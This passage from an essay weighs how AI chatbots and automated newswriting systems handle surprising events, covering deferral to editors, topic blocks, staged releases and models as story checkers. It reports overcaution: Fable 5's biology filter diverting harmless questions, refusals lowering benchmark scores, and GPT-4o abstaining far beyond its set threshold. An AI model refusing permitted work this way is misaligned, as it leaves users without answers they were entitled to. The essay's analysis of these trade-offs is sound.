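The fixed threshold wastes the editor's time on Latin and doesn't use their knowledge of the bridge. Researchers have tried learning to defer in medicine, where a doctor is already there to take over. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), for example, cites a 2022 paper by Liu, Gallego and Barbieri on its use in computer-aided diagnosis.

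Unanticipated events cause trouble here too, because past cases don't include them. If the system estimates its chance of being right about Maduro at 98 per cent and the editor's at 99, the difference is too small to justify asking, and it gives the outdated answer. A newsroom could reduce this problem by training the system on questions about events after the model's cutoff, which would include many cases where the model was highly confident but the editor, who had read the news, was right.

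A newsroom has editors to consult, but a public chatbot usually doesn't. If a chatbot gets ten million news questions a day and refers 1 per cent to editors, who can each answer 200 a day, the company needs 500 editors on duty daily. The answers still wouldn't be reliable, because editors miss errors too, especially rare ones.

Sending the user to a better source takes far less effort. For US voting questions, the obvious source is the state's official election website, but ChatGPT and Google AI directed voters there less than half the time in tests that the States United Democracy Center published in August 2026. Voting procedures are about as predictable as news subjects get, so this result gives little reason to expect chatbots to refer users elsewhere on surprising questions without specific instructions.

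### Blocking a whole topic

The closest parallel to NTB's refusal to automate exceptional matches is when companies block a subject altogether. Bernard found that Google's ordinary search still left out AI answers for election queries in June 2026, though its Gemini chatbot and AI search mode had begun responding to them. Such a block is easy to understand and prevents all confabulation on the queries it covers, but it also withholds every correct answer to them.

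The best-documented recent example comes from biology. Anthropic feared that someone might use Claude Fable 5 to develop a biological weapon, so at launch a smaller AI system detected almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable Claude model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that this affected many harmless requests, such as help with understanding symptoms or lab results. An update in August reduced the diversions by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's tests.

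*Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows how much such a block can lower a model's score. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent when another Claude model answered the questions it refused. Counting the refusals as failures cut the score to 55.56 per cent and put the model in 94th place. But its score on the tester's overall index fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent. Someone who looked only at the index would conclude that the refusals hardly mattered, even though a biology student would find the model nearly useless.

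The harm from blocking breaking news would be similarly concentrated. People ask most about an earthquake or an attack in the hours when a chatbot is least reliable, and some of them need to decide what to do. Readers lost little when Apple suspended its news summaries because they could still see the original alerts. A chatbot that refuses to discuss an earthquake should at least direct the user to the seismologists' page, much as Fable 5 passes a refused question to another model.

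Models can also be too cautious even when nothing blocks them from answering. Moon cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47 per cent of questions, although its instructions set the threshold at only 10 per cent. Companies have a commercial reason to avoid refusals on politics, since OpenAI and Anthropic both count declining to discuss certain political topics as a fault in their bias tests, according to Bernard.

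The more basic problem is that someone has to name a topic before it can be blocked. Companies can block election topics because elections are scheduled. Nobody had a rule about the capture of a president, and a block broad enough to include it would have had to cover all recent foreign news.

### Releasing a model in stages

The AP had people check every automated earnings story for about three months. AI companies also release some models gradually, but usually faster. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026).

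A trial of a few days is long enough to find faults that affect many ordinary questions, but it is a poor test of how a model handles surprises. If an event on the scale of the Maduro raid happens once a month on average, a five-day trial has an 85 per cent chance of not including one.

Language models are easier to test on unanticipated events than template software, because they are released months after their knowledge cutoff. Events from those months are missing from a model's training data but known to its testers. Before release, testers can ask about hundreds of real surprises, with search on and off, and mix in equally surprising events that didn't happen. A newsroom testing a template can only rerun it on old data.

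The results would apply only to the version tested. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often on factual questions than Mythos 5, and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. A newsroom that had based its checks on the older model would have to repeat its tests. Template software doesn't change until somebody edits it.

### A list of fields and a reader of context

The earthquake notice for Harrow Bend had six fields, so a careful programmer could write a check for each field and for odd combinations of them, and know when the list of checks was complete. A language model can take any text as input and write about anything, so nobody can write a check for every kind of claim it might make.

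Instructions to a language model are less dependable than a hold rule that stops every story with an empty field. Moon trained a version of the open model OLMo 3 to abstain according to a stated threshold, but the model stopped abstaining when the prompt had one extra line. It also did not consistently follow thresholds it had not been trained on.

The best counterargument is that a language model can react to problems nobody wrote a rule for. Quakebot's template had no way to flag the impossible year in the 2017 email, but a current language model would very likely notice it if asked to look for anything odd. It could also recognise from a transcript that a stadium roof had fallen or that a player was saying goodbye.

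Language models seem to do better at noticing a problem when the wording of a question points to it than when the question leaves out necessary details. Three leading chatbots flagged most of the false details that Suzgun and colleagues put into news questions, without being given rules for what to check. In AbstentionBench, performance ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions with missing details.

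So the most promising use of a language model in automated newswriting may be as an extra reader that can stop a story but can't write or change one. It couldn't introduce false facts, but it could miss errors or delay stories unnecessarily. If a delay costs $20 and a serious error costs $2,000, catching one error would cover the cost of 100 unnecessary delays. But the model would need to read more than the earthquake notice to learn that the bridge at Harrow Bend had fallen.
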